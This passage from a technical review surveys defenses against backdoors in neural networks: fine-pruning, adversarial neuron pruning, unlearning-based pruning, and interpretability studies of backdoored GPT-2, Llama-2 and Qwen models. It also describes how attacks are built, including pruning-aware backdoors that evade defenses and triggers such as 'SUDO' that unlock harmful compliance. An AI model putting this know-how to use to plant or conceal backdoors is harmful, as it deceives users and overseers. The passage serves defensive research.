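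That much agrees with the argument, but the gradients were very small for all the neurons. The neurons most closely tied to the backdoor, measured by how much the trigger changed their activation, did not have noticeably smaller gradients than the others. Zhu and colleagues explain that the network already fits the clean data well, so training has almost nothing to correct. The gradient for the outgoing weights, δ · a, is close to zero when the neuron is silent and also when the network's answers are already right. Liu and colleagues' argument relies on a being zero, whereas Zhu and colleagues' measurements point to a small δ. So fine-tuning can fail on a backdoor even if its neurons are active on clean inputs.

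Zhu and colleagues also fine-tuned networks with nine other backdoors. On one whose trigger was a small fixed patch, the kind Gu and colleagues had used, fine-tuning alone cut the ASR from 93.79% to 1.70%. One would most expect dormant neurons in this network, so fine-tuning should have had the least effect on it. The zero-gradient result is mathematically correct, but it is a poor guide to whether a particular backdoor will survive clean training.

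### When clean and triggered inputs use the same neurons

Pruning depends on the backdoor using neurons that clean inputs don't. Liu and colleagues found that an attacker who expects pruning can build a backdoor that doesn't. In their pruning-aware attack, clean and triggered inputs activate the same small set of channels, which made up about 16% of the last convolutional layer in the face network, about 3% in the traffic-sign network and about 15% in the speech network. The backdoors still worked, with an ASR of 99.8% on faces, 89.9% on traffic signs and 78% on speech. The clean accuracy of the face and speech networks was almost the same as with the ordinary attack.

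A channel can be useful for ordinary images and also signal the trigger, because a ReLU can output any nonnegative number. Suppose a channel outputs about 3 on clean stop signs and 9 on ones with the trigger sticker. A later neuron that computes ReLU(a − 5), where a is the channel's output, is active only on the signs with the sticker. Liu and colleagues also point out that a trigger could work by suppressing channels that are normally active. In both cases, the channel's average activation on clean inputs doesn't reveal that it is part of a backdoor.

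Pruning did badly against these networks. The channels with the lowest average activations have nothing to do with the backdoor, so removing them has no effect, and the defender then starts removing channels that the normal task needs. On faces, clean accuracy had fallen below 23% by the time the ASR began to drop. On speech, clean accuracy and the ASR fell together, and reducing the ASR to 13%, the level pruning had reached before, now lowered clean accuracy by 55 points instead of 4. On traffic signs, clean accuracy fell and the ASR stayed high.

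Ordinary poisoning tends to produce dormant backdoor neurons, but an attacker can avoid them. The finding of Gu and colleagues is still correct for their own networks. However, a defender who finds no suspicious dormant neurons has learned little about whether there is a backdoor, and later methods look for other signs.

Fine-tuning has a better chance here, because the neurons that carry the backdoor are active on clean inputs and so have nonzero gradients, which lets clean training change them. This may not harm the backdoor, though, since the clean loss doesn't reward the network for ignoring the trigger. The backdoor weakens only if the weights that implement it happen to move as the network adjusts to clean data. Whether they move far enough has to be tested by experiment.

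### Combining the two steps

In fine-pruning, the defender prunes until clean accuracy suffers and then fine-tunes the pruned network on clean data. Against an ordinary backdoor, pruning is meant to remove the backdoor neurons, and fine-tuning to recover the lost accuracy. Against a pruning-aware one, pruning removes only idle neurons, and fine-tuning is meant to disrupt the backdoor. Liu and colleagues tested the combination in both cases:

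| Network and attack | ASR, no defense | ASR, fine-tuning | ASR, fine-pruning | Clean accuracy, no defense | Clean accuracy, fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face, ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| Face, pruning-aware | 99.8% | 0% | 0% | 97.4% | 97.7% |
| Speech, ordinary | 77% | 43.5% | 2% | 99.0% | 98.8% |
| Speech, pruning-aware | 78% | 52% | 0% | 98.8% | 98.6% |
| Traffic signs, ordinary | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% | 84.9% | 87.3% |
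| Traffic signs, pruning-aware | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% | 82.0% | 87.4% |

Fine-pruning eliminated or nearly eliminated the face and speech backdoors, and clean accuracy fell by at most 0.2 points. For speech, it also did better than pruning alone, which had left an attack success rate of 13%.

Fine-pruning weakens the traffic-sign backdoors but doesn't remove them. Liu and colleagues note that the attack is easier here because any wrong label counts as a success. From the table, the share of stickered signs that the network reads correctly rises from under 1% to about 62% for the ordinary attack, and from about 8% to about 55% for the pruning-aware one. Even Gu and colleagues' honest network had an "ASR" of about 9%, so the backdoor probably accounts for most, but not all, of the remaining ASRs of 28.8% and 36.6%.

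The face-network results can't show whether the two steps complement each other, because fine-tuning alone was enough against both attacks. The traffic-sign results fit the explanation well. Fine-tuning alone cut the attack success rate by 7 points for the ordinary attack and 48 for the pruning-aware one, and adding pruning made a big difference only for the ordinary attack.

The speech results don't fit this explanation. Fine-tuning alone cut the attack success rate by 33.5 points for the ordinary attack but by only 26 for the pruning-aware one, even though the pruning-aware backdoor sits in neurons that clean data activates. And if pruning removed only idle neurons in the pruning-aware case, fine-pruning and fine-tuning should have left similar attack success rates, but the rate was 0% with fine-pruning and 52% with fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues nevertheless write that the two defenses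 work equally well against a pruning-aware attacker, which is true for faces and roughly true for traffic signs.

One possible reason is that pruning removes more than idle neurons. The defender stops only when clean accuracy has dropped, so she has probably removed some channels that the task uses. The network then makes mistakes on clean data, δ is no longer close to zero, and fine-tuning has to change the remaining weights a lot to recover accuracy. This would disturb any backdoor that shares those weights. Zhu and colleagues' finding that gradients are tiny in a network that already fits its data makes this more plausible, but Liu and colleagues didn't test it. A useful control would be to remove random active channels until accuracy drops by the same amount, and then fine-tune.

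To choose between the defenses, Liu and colleagues treat the problem as a game. The defender's score is clean accuracy minus ASR, and the attacker wants that score to be as low as possible. For speech the scores are:

| Defense | Ordinary attack | Pruning-aware attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.555 | 0.468 |
| Fine-pruning | 0.968 | 0.986 |

Fine-pruning gives the defender a higher score than fine-tuning against either attack, so she should use it whichever attack she expects. Liu and colleagues also argue that an attacker who expects fine-tuning should choose the ordinary attack. This is true for traffic signs but not for speech, where the defender's score with fine-tuning is 0.555 against the ordinary attack and only 0.468 against the other. The game also includes only two attacks, both of which were known when they built the defense.

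Over a wider set of backdoors, fine-pruning has a smaller and less consistent advantage over fine-tuning alone. Zhu and colleagues compared the two defenses on their ten backdoors, which had an average ASR of 95.71% before any defense. Fine-tuning alone reduced the average to 38.81%, and fine-pruning reduced it to 21.72%. Fine-pruning helped most on the blended trigger, where it left an ASR of 8.32%, compared with 82.22% for fine-tuning. But it did worse than fine-tuning on four of the ten, including a backdoor planted without any wrong labels in the training data, where it left an ASR of 78.72%, compared with 10.76% for fine-tuning. Pruning the least active channels first can therefore make the subsequent training less effective, which doesn't follow from Liu and colleagues' account.

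### The limits that Liu and colleagues state

Liu and colleagues tested three networks, all convolutional with ReLUs, and say they can't be sure the defense applies to other kinds, such as the recurrent networks that people then used for language. The zero-gradient argument depends on neurons that output exactly zero, which many transformers don't have. Liu and colleagues also pruned only the last convolutional layer, so their results don't show how a backdoor is spread over earlier layers.

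*Fine-Pruning* does not claim to guarantee that the backdoor is removed. Fine-tuning continues training from a starting point that the attacker chose. If a set of weights near that point does well on clean data and still contains the backdoor, fine-tuning may settle there. The paper does not prove that an attacker couldn't find such a starting point.

Later experiments suggest that such starting points are common even when the attacker isn't looking for them. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) followed networks with four different backdoors through fine-tuning. The loss on clean data fell steadily, but the networks stayed in a region where the backdoor still worked. The experimenters used all the clean data they had, so a shortage of data was not the cause. (Separately, fine-tuning on a small dataset can greatly reduce accuracy, according to *Dataset Security for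 Machine Learning*.) Pushing the weights away from their starting values helped remove the backdoors while keeping clean performance.

Liu and colleagues had suggested a similar approach, adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning. With enough noise, fine-tuning amounts to training from scratch, so the network must forget the backdoor, but the defender then needs as much computation as full training. They left open how much noise is enough. *PBP* (2024), a defense for networks that detect malicious software, uses a more targeted version of the idea. It is based on the observation that networks fine-tuned on clean data often converge back to the backdoored behavior, whichever fine-tuning method the defender uses. *PBP* therefore first perturbs the weights to disrupt the backdoor neurons, so that the network has to change more to recover its accuracy.

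## Finding backdoor neurons that are not dormant

Liu and colleagues designed their pruning-aware backdoors to avoid dormant neurons, so those networks show that this is possible, but not how often it happens without such design. Researchers have since tested fine-pruning on many more backdoors, most of them not designed to resist it, and it fails on a large share of them. Some other methods of identifying backdoor neurons disable the same backdoors by removing a few dozen neurons. A small part of the network may therefore carry a backdoor even when that part is active on clean inputs.

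### Fine-pruning on more attacks

Fine-pruning became a standard baseline, so papers that propose a new way to find backdoor neurons usually report results for it too. Five such papers from 2021 to 2024 used CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, and an 18-layer convolutional network, either a ResNet-18 or a close variant. Wu and Wang tested six attacks in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (2021). Zheng, Tang and colleagues tested seven in *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons* (2022), and Li, Lyu and colleagues tested twelve in *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (2023). In 2024, Li, Jiang and Yi tested ten in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, and Lin, Liu and colleagues tested eight in *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes*. Some triggers in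 these attacks are small patches, while others cover the whole image, warp it slightly or differ from image to image.

Averaged over the attacks in each paper, fine-pruning did as follows:

| Test on CIFAR-10 | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Wang | 97.6% | 21.3% | 94.0% | 92.0% |
| Zheng and colleagues | 98.3% | 50.5% | 94.3% | 88.4% |
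| Li, Lyu and colleagues | 96.3% | 56.5% | 93.5% | 85.8% |
| Li, Jiang and Yi | 99.4% | 60.2% | 92.9% | 84.4% |
| Lin and colleagues | 97.3% | 54.7% | 91.3% | 91.8% |

(Li, Jiang and Yi print 94.4% as the average clean accuracy before any defense, but their ten individual figures average 92.9%.)

Results vary widely around these averages. In the tests of Lin and colleagues, fine-pruning left an ASR of 0.04% on one attack and 99.26% on another. Results also vary between papers for nominally the same attack. On a small patch trigger, where one would most expect dormant neurons, fine-pruning left an ASR of 3% in one paper and 57% in another, with the other three in between. Presumably much of this difference comes from the amount of clean data, the stopping point for pruning and the fine-tuning settings.

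Fine-pruning mostly did worse on larger images or datasets with more classes. Li, Lyu and colleagues also tested it against five attacks on photographs from twelve ImageNet classes, where it cut the average attack success rate only from 93.9% to 91.2%, while clean accuracy fell by 7.5 points.

Three of the papers also tested fine-tuning without pruning, and in all three it left a lower average attack success rate on CIFAR-10 than fine-pruning did. In Lin and colleagues' tests, the rate was 34.8% after fine-tuning and 54.7% after fine-pruning. Zhu and colleagues had found the opposite across their ten backdoors, so pruning dormant neurons first doesn't reliably help.

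Pruning has also worked poorly on object detectors. In *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026), every pruning threshold between 10% and 90% that lowered the ASR also ruined normal detection. Against attacks that make objects disappear, the ASR rose with the threshold, perhaps because a damaged detector misses objects anyway.

Comparing fine-pruning with most of the newer methods doesn't isolate the effect of the dormancy criterion, because fine-pruning removes channels only from the last convolutional layer, while those methods prune every layer. *Walling up Backdoors in Intrusion Detection Systems* (2019) separates the criterion from the choice of layers, though on a network that classifies internet traffic, not images. Pruning by average activation didn't remove the backdoor, whether it covered all the layers, only the first or only the last. Many neurons'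 activations were partly correlated with the trigger's presence, so most neurons seemed to be used for both the backdoor and ordinary traffic.

### The largest activation

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, looked for neurons whose activations become unusually large when the trigger is present. They summarized the activations of the last convolutional layer with three norms, each of which reduces a list of numbers to one:

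ℓ₁ = |a₁| + |a₂| + …

ℓ₂ = √(a₁² + a₂² + …)

ℓ∞ = the largest |aᵢ|

A small trigger affects only a few positions in an image, so it may barely change the sum of a channel's activations but greatly change their maximum. Suppose a channel's map has 16 positions, all with an activation of 1, and the trigger raises one of them to 9. Then ℓ₁ rises from 16 to 24, ℓ₂ from 4 to about 9.8, and ℓ∞ from 1 to 9. In the network that Xu and colleagues examined, the trigger raised all three norms, and ℓ∞ the most.

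Xu and colleagues' defense removes neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold. The threshold starts at the largest activation on clean images, about 32, and the defender lowers it as long as clean accuracy stays high. She needs test images but doesn't have to know the trigger. For their analysis, Xu and colleagues also used a substitute trigger that they reconstructed from the network with an existing method.

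Xu and colleagues tested the rule on one network, an AlexNet that classifies German traffic signs. At a threshold of 7, the ASR fell from 81.6% to 48.4% and clean accuracy from 96.9% to 95.2%. At a threshold of 6, the ASR was still 43.0%, and clean accuracy was down to 91.4%. They don't say how many of the layer's 128 neurons the rule removed. The rule doesn't require the neurons to be dormant on clean images, and once the threshold is well below 32, it can remove neurons that clean images activate strongly.

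A modest result on one network did not extend to others. When Zheng and colleagues tested ℓ∞ pruning against seven attacks on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate stayed above 88% for six of them.

### Sensitivity to small changes in the weights

Wu and Wang's method, Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP), grew out of an experiment in which they perturbed the network's neurons and left the images alone. They scaled each neuron's weights and bias up or down by a limited percentage, choosing the changes that most increased the network's errors on clean images. After such a change, a neuron outputs

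a = φ((1 + δ) w a′ + (1 + ξ) b)

where δ and ξ lie between −ε and ε. For the same ε, two backdoored networks made more errors than an honest one. Most of their errors were the attacker's label, even though none of the images contained the trigger.

Wu and Wang's explanation assumes that backdoor neurons are dormant, meaning they output almost nothing on clean images, and that a small push activates them. But multiplying a neuron's weights and bias can't activate it if it is far enough below its threshold. For example, the one-pixel detector has weight 4 and bias −2. If a clean image has a brightness of 0.4 at that pixel, the sum is 1.6 − 2 = −0.4 and the neuron doesn't fire. With ε = 0.4, raising the weight to 5.6 and shrinking the bias to −1.2 brings the sum to 1.04, so the neuron fires. If the pixel is completely dark, the weight has no effect and the sum is still −1.2. The experiment can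 therefore expose a nearly dormant neuron, but it can't expose a deeply dormant one unless changes in earlier layers alter that neuron's input.

To turn this into a defense, Wu and Wang give each neuron a mask m between 0 and 1, which multiplies its weights, and look for the masks that solve

min over m of [ α · L(m w, b) + (1 − α) · max over δ, ξ of L((m + δ) w, (1 + ξ) b) ]

L is the loss on clean data. The first term keeps the masked network accurate. In the second term, the inner maximization finds the most damaging changes to the neurons, and the outer minimization lowers the masks of neurons through which such changes do the most harm. The algorithm alternates between a step on the changes and a step on the masks, and then removes every neuron whose mask is below 0.2. Wu and Wang set α to 0.2 and ε to 0.4. (In networks with batch normalization they change the scale and shift that follow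 the normalization, because the normalization could cancel changes to the weights and bias.)

ANP needs a few clean images and no fine-tuning afterward. With 500 images, it cut the average ASR over Wu and Wang's six attacks from 97.6% to 1.2% and lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 points. Their ResNet-18 has 4,810 neurons, counting each channel as one neuron, and the ASR became low after they removed about 5% of them. In a small handwritten-digit classifier, removing two neurons from the second layer left an ASR of 0.43% and a clean accuracy of 99.04%. Removing 150 neurons from the fully connected layer left an ASR of 4.42% and a clean accuracy of 92.48%, so the choice of layer mattered more than the number of neurons removed.

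Wu and Wang acknowledge that sensitivity isn't unique to backdoor neurons. Against a blended trigger, which covers the whole image faintly, ANP with one optimization step per round removed 233 neurons, and the ASR afterward was 0.46%. With ten steps, which find more damaging changes, it removed 296 neurons, but the ASR was 31.34%. The stronger search made so many neurons appear sensitive that the ranking no longer separated the backdoor neurons from the rest.

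### Recorded statistics that don't match clean data

Zheng and colleagues call a neuron a backdoor neuron if pruning it lowers the network's loss on triggered images, computed with their correct labels, by more than a chosen amount. The definition considers neurons one at a time, so a neuron would not qualify if another could take over its role in the backdoor.

They found that such neurons respond differently to clean and triggered images before the ReLU is applied. Over the training images, an ordinary neuron's pre-activations (its values before the ReLU) form roughly one bell curve, while a backdoor neuron's form two, one for clean images and one for triggered images. The ReLU hides part of this difference because it turns every negative value into zero.

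A defender who has the poisoned training set can look for the double curve directly. Zheng and colleagues train a network on it, rescale every neuron's pre-activations to the same variance, and prune the neurons whose distribution has unusually low entropy. (For a given variance, a single bell curve has the highest possible entropy.)

A defender who has only the finished network can use its batch normalization layers. During training, each of these layers records the mean and variance of every neuron's input. If some of the training images contained the trigger, the record is a mixture of both kinds of image. The defender runs clean images through the network, computes the clean mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and compares them with the recorded μ_r and σ_r:

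D = ln(σ_r / σ_c) + (σ_c² + (μ_c − μ_r)²) / (2σ_r²) − 1/2

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two bell curves, a measure of how far apart they are. Suppose a neuron's inputs have a mean of 0 on clean images and 6 on triggered ones, each with a standard deviation of 1, and that 10% of the training images contained the trigger. The layer records a mean of 0.6 and a variance of 4.24, so D is about 0.38. For a neuron that the trigger doesn't affect, D is 0. If the attacker poisons only 1% of the images, D is about 0.02, which is much harder to tell from noise.

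This rule doesn't depend on dormancy, because D is unaffected by the learned shift that the layer adds after normalizing. That shift affects whether the neuron fires. In the example, the normalized clean mean is −0.29 and the triggered mean is 2.62. With a shift of −1.5, the neuron is silent on clean images and active on triggered ones, but with a shift of 1.5 it is active on both.

In each layer, the defender removes the neurons whose D is more than three standard deviations above the layer's average, which can never be more than 10% of the layer's neurons. With 500 clean images, this pruning left an average ASR of 3.2% over the seven attacks on CIFAR-10, and average clean accuracy fell by only 0.4 points. For three of the attacks, ten clean images were enough. Zheng and colleagues say that the method works only when the trigger shifts the backdoor neurons' distribution noticeably. It also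 needs batch normalization, because other networks don't store statistics of each neuron's distribution during training.

### Unlearning and then recovering

Reconstructive Neuron Pruning (RNP), the method of Li, Lyu and colleagues, first damages the network on purpose. The defender takes about 500 clean images and trains the network to get them wrong:

max over θ of L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights, and the training stops when clean accuracy has fallen to the level of guessing. She then freezes the damaged weights, θ̂, and gives each filter a mask between 0 and 1. Training only the masks, she tries to make the network accurate again on the same images:

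min over m of L(m θ̂)

Finally she returns to the original network and prunes the filters whose masks ended up close to zero.

Li, Lyu and colleagues explain that clean training data mostly damages the clean features, and that the network then repurposes backdoor neurons to compensate. There may be a simpler explanation. They report that the damaged network tends to give every clean image the attacker's label. The masks start at 1 and can only shrink, so the easiest way to reduce the errors is to turn down the filters that push toward that label. Training individual weights in the second step, instead of one mask per filter, didn't expose the backdoor because the network could undo the damage.

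Across twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, RNP cut the average ASR from 96.3% to 5.0%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.5% to 92.2%. It removed 28 to 155 neurons per attack, about 0.6% to 3.2% of the total by Wu and Wang's count for a ResNet-18. ANP removed 42 to 199 on the same attacks. For the small patch trigger, RNP removed 41 neurons and left an ASR of 0.2%. By contrast, Liu and colleagues had to remove more than two thirds of a layer's channels before the ASR dropped, probably because ranking by clean activation puts the idle channels first.

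RNP doesn't check whether the neurons it removes are dormant. Li, Lyu and colleagues describe backdoor neurons as dormant, but their definitions allow one neuron to serve both the clean task and the backdoor. This sharing is likely in one of their twelve attacks, where the attacker optimizes the backdoor's features to collide with clean ones. On a network backdoored with this attack, ANP removed 199 neurons, which left an attack success rate of 74.8% and lowered clean accuracy from 94.7% to 82.0%. RNP removed 155 neurons, which left an attack success rate of 1.8% and a clean accuracy of 90.9%.

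The paper that introduced the method also reports that it struggles when the attacker poisons 1% of the training data or less, and that it loses too much clean accuracy on small architectures such as EfficientNet. Clean accuracy can also fall when the defender uses more clean data. With 5,000 images for the unlearning step, it fell below 30% for some attacks, possibly because the defender then prunes clean neurons by accident.

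### Weight change during unlearning

Lin and colleagues use the same first step but skip the masks. They train the network to fail on clean images, then add up how far each neuron's weights have moved:

NWC = |θ̂₁ − θ₁| + |θ̂₂ − θ₂| + …

NWC stands for neuron weight change. To check what it measures, the researchers repeated the unlearning on triggered images, which a real defender wouldn't have. The neurons that changed most in one run also tended to change most in the other. The researchers also ranked neurons by how much the trigger changes each one's activation. The NWC ranking agreed with this ranking better than those of fine-pruning, ANP and RNP did.

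Li, Lyu and colleagues say that unlearning on clean data leaves the backdoor features almost unchanged, but Lin and colleagues found that it mainly increased the backdoor neurons' activations on triggered images and had little effect on their activations on clean images. In Lin and colleagues' account, strengthening these neurons can by itself make a network fail on clean images. Both groups agree that the damaged network relies more on the backdoor than the original did.

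The neurons with the largest NWC are not dormant. They tend to have higher activations on both clean and triggered images, especially triggered ones. A defender who removes the least active neurons first would therefore remove these neurons late.

Because these neurons also help with clean images, Lin and colleagues remove only some of their weights. They select the 15% of neurons with the largest NWC, zero the 70% of their weights that changed most, and then fine-tune with a penalty on large gradients. With 5% of the training data as clean images, the method cut the average ASR over eight attacks from 97.3% to 2.2% without lowering average clean accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it cut the ASR from 99.2% to 1.0%, and clean accuracy fell from 56.2% to 53.8%.

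Much of this depends on the fine-tuning. On four attacks, Lin and colleagues measured clean accuracy before any repair, once zeroing had reduced the ASR to 0.05% or less. It was between 81% and 83%, about 10 points below the starting value, and between 70% and 76% when they zeroed every weight of the selected neurons. Ordinary fine-tuning then restored clean accuracy but also brought back some of the backdoor, with ASRs between 1.7% and 7.6%.

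### Repeating the experiments

Each of these papers reports that its own method works best. Tests by other groups are a better guide, and they disagree. The blended trigger shows this most clearly:

| Test on CIFAR-10 | ASR after fine-pruning | ASR after ANP | ASR after RNP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Wang | 65.4% | 0.5% | not tested |
| Zheng and colleagues | 90.9% | 5.0% | not tested |
| Li, Lyu and colleagues | 68.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
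| Li, Jiang and Yi | 76.4% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Lin and colleagues | 99.3% | 84.9% | 79.7% |

Differences in the trigger may explain part of the gap. Wu and Wang blend random noise into the images, and the 2023 and 2024 papers by the two Li groups describe the attack the same way. Lin and colleagues describe it as blending in a fixed picture. No clean photograph looks like random noise, so a network might learn separate neurons for it, whereas a picture contains edges and shapes that existing neurons already detect. None of the papers tests this, and the defenses' settings also differ.

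Tuning is another likely reason. Li, Lyu and colleagues adjusted the settings of the older defenses to perform best against each attack, and Li, Jiang and Yi did much the same. A real defender can't do this without triggered images.

*TARE* (2026) gives results for ANP under a rule that a defender could follow. The rule keeps Wu and Wang's ε and number of steps, and prunes as much as possible without lowering clean accuracy on the defender's own images by more than two points. This left an average ASR of 51% and cleared the backdoor in only 3 of 14 installations. Pruning a fixed 20% of neurons cleared the backdoor in 5 of 8 installations, but it lowered clean accuracy by 7.7 points on average and destroyed the network in 2 of the 8. The clean-accuracy limit stopped the pruning too early, as it can in fine-pruning.

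Lin and colleagues found a similar problem with RNP. On Tiny ImageNet, it reduced the average ASR to 0.02%, but clean accuracy fell from 56.2% to 32.2%. Against one CIFAR-10 attack, it changed neither ASR nor clean accuracy.

### Necessary but not dedicated

Despite these failures, there is fairly strong evidence that a small set of neurons is necessary for the backdoor in the usual test case, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with ordinary data poisoning. Li, Jiang and Yi removed 30 neurons from each network, about 0.6% by Wu and Wang's count, choosing them partly by the size of their weights. The average ASR over ten attacks fell from 99.4% to 4.0%, and clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. On the ImageNet subset, removing 30 neurons from a larger network left an average ASR of 4.1%. They didn't fine-tune the networks afterward, so the removal itself must have disabled the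 backdoors.

The 30 neurons may not all matter, so the number is an upper limit on how many a defender has to remove. It is also an average over attacks that vary a lot. The ASR was still 20.4% for one of the ten attacks and 9.7% for another. *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026) describes its backdoor, which survives both fine-pruning and RNP, as distributed across the network. Surviving these methods doesn't prove that a backdoor is distributed, though, because the search may have missed a small set of neurons. Liu and colleagues' pruning-aware backdoors survived pruning although they used only a small share of a layer's channels.

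The evidence that the selected neurons are sufficient to produce the backdoor behavior is indirect. Wu and Wang's perturbed networks and the damaged networks of Li, Lyu and colleagues give the attacker's label without the trigger. But both experiments change neurons throughout the network, not only the ones that the defense later removes. Copying the activations of the 30 or 40 selected neurons from a triggered run into a clean one would test sufficiency directly.

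The claim that backdoor neurons are dedicated to the backdoor fits the evidence worst. Li, Jiang and Yi removed filters one at a time and measured the change in loss on clean images and on triggered images with the attacker's label. Removing some filters raised only one of the two losses, and removing others raised neither. But for six kinds of backdoor, removing some filters raised both, and they call these hybrid filters. This method probably undercounts hybrid filters, because removing a filter would not raise the loss on a task where other filters can replace it.

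The small loss of clean accuracy after pruning can make the neurons look more dedicated to the backdoor than they are. Suppose four channels all help to recognize trucks and one of them also detects the trigger. Removing that channel disables the backdoor but barely affects truck recognition, because the other three channels are enough. Classifiers with ten classes and thousands of neurons probably have a lot of this redundancy, which may be one reason why pruning them reduces clean accuracy so little. Networks with less redundancy should lose more, and both EfficientNet and the Tiny ImageNet results for RNP fit this.

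Li, Jiang and Yi suggest that the two tasks separate within a hybrid filter, with some weights for the backdoor and others for clean images. Lin and colleagues' results only partly support this. Zeroing the most-changed weights instead of whole neurons preserved 6 to 11 more points of clean accuracy, but the networks still lost about 10 points before fine-tuning repaired them.

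## Attention heads and MLP layers in language models backdoored by fine-tuning

Fine-pruning looks for neurons that output zero on clean inputs, but an attention head has no such state. Its attention weights always sum to one, so it writes something into the residual stream on every prompt. Studies of language models have therefore mostly used ablation and patching, instead of dormancy, to find which heads, MLP layers or neurons a backdoor depends on. Their findings differ on which kind of component matters most and how few components are enough to produce the backdoor.

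### Early MLP layers in GPT-2

Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, say they were the first to try to reverse-engineer a language model's backdoor. They used GPT-2 models in two sizes, the larger being GPT-2 Medium, with 24 layers and 355 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on paragraphs from books and poisoned 3% of them by inserting a three-word phrase near the beginning and replacing a later sentence with a highly toxic one.

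The smaller model was a toy with three layers and 338,000 parameters, trained on strings of words without grammar. Every word was positive or negative (or neutral, in a second version), and words of the same kind followed each other. The trigger was a particular positive word, after which the text turned negative. Lamparth and Reuel measured the share of negative words among the model's ten most likely next words. After a positive word and the trigger, this share was 0.35 in the first version and 0.23 in the second.

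For GPT-2 Medium, the reported attack success rate (ASR) is the average probability of toxicity that a separate classifier assigns to the model's output, not the share of inputs on which the attack succeeds. It was 0.29 with the trigger and 0.03 without it, so the backdoor was weak.

To locate the backdoor, they replaced one layer at a time with its average output on inputs without the trigger. In the toy model, doing this to any of the three MLP layers brought the negative share to zero. Replacing the second attention layer raised it. But attention was not irrelevant, since in the first version replacing the third attention layer cut the share from 0.35 to 0.08. In GPT-2 Medium the scores were:

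| Layer | ASR with attention ablated | ASR with MLP ablated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 7 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

Ablating either half of the first layer made the model's text incoherent, so the score of 0.00 there is weak evidence about the backdoor. The MLPs in layers 2, 3, 4 and 6 are the main candidates for the backdoor's location. Ablating layers 9 to 24 had no significant effect. Removing the MLPs of layers 2 and 3 together left a score of 0.12, hardly lower than the 0.13 from removing layer 3's alone, so much of the remaining backdoor depended on other parts of the model.

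### Replacing a layer with a few directions

As a check, Lamparth and Reuel tried to put the backdoor back with a much simpler part. They collected an MLP layer's outputs on their test inputs and found the principal components, the directions along which those outputs vary most. They then replaced the layer with

f(h) = σ₁ (a₁ · h) a₁ + σ₂ (a₂ · h) a₂ + …

Here h is the vector that enters the layer, a₁ and a₂ are principal components of length 1, and the σ's are adjustable numbers. This replacement is called PCP (principal component projection) ablation. Suppose a₁ is (0.6, 0.8), σ₁ is 3 and there is no second component. An input of (2, 1) has strength 2 along a₁, so the replacement outputs 6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.6, 4.8). An input of (4, −3) has strength 0, so the replacement outputs (0, 0).

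In the toy model, one such direction (or two, in the version with neutral words) could replace the first MLP layer and reproduce the original scores on every type of input. Multiplying σ₁ by 0.6 turned the backdoor off, and multiplying it by 1.1 made it stronger. These results are less impressive because the σ's had been tuned to match the original scores. Replacing the first MLP layer also made the toy model worse at predicting words, raising its validation loss from 5.46 to 6.25, although replacing the third MLP layer did not increase the loss.

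In GPT-2 Medium, the method recovered only part of the backdoor. With two directions in each of layers 2 and 3, the score rose from 0.12 to 0.19, well short of 0.29. Other σ values lowered it to 0.07. Inserting the same kind of replacement into a GPT-2 Medium without a backdoor produced a score of 0.03. Also overwriting 40% of the embedding weights of the trigger's tokens with those of a curse word raised the score to 0.06.

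That last difference is one reason they name the embedding along with the early MLPs. The other is that, in the toy model, inputs with the trigger formed their own cluster after the first layer, even though the trigger was an ordinary positive word before the poisoning.

Lamparth and Reuel also froze one MLP layer of GPT-2 Medium during the poisoned fine-tuning, so that it could not learn any part of the backdoor. Freezing layer 2 reduced the final score from 0.29 to 0.14. Freezing layer 13, 16 or 22 reduced it at least as much, to between 0.12 and 0.14, even though ablation had revealed nothing important that late in the network. They acknowledge that this result is less localized, and suggest that freezing a layer changes where training puts the backdoor. A backdoor this weak may also be easy to disturb from any layer. They describe their evidence as "compelling and empirical, but not necessary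 and sufficient."

### Three backdoors in two larger models

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, studied attention heads and much stronger backdoors in much larger models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They fine-tuned each model for 16 passes through 1,000 samples, 10% of them poisoned. They used LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weight matrices fixed and trains a small correction to each. The corrections covered all the matrices in the attention and MLP layers, and each had rank 16, so it could change a matrix's output along at most 16 directions.

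There were three backdoors:

- The news backdoor makes the model give the wrong category for a news article. The trigger is a passage from *Romeo and Juliet* wrapped around the prompt. (The paper's main text and appendix disagree on whether "World" becomes "Sports" or the reverse.)
- The refusal backdoor makes the model answer any request with "I am sorry. I cannot help with that." The trigger is "Current year: 2024" at the start of the prompt.
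- The jailbreak backdoor makes the model comply with harmful requests. The trigger is the word "SUDO" at a random position.

Yu and colleagues first trained small classifiers, called probes, to tell triggered prompts from clean ones using only the residual stream at the last token. From layer 1 on, the probes were right 90% to 100% of the time. A probe trained on one layer also worked on neighboring layers, and after layer 17 most probes worked on most later layers. They conclude that the model builds up a "backdoor feature" step by step until it drives the output.

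The probes support a weaker claim, that information about the trigger reaches the last token. This has to be true of any working backdoor, since the response starts there. The probes don't show that the model uses the information in the form they detect. A model without a backdoor might also carry information about "Current year: 2024" or a passage of Shakespeare to the last token, so probing one would be a useful control.

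### Scoring each head

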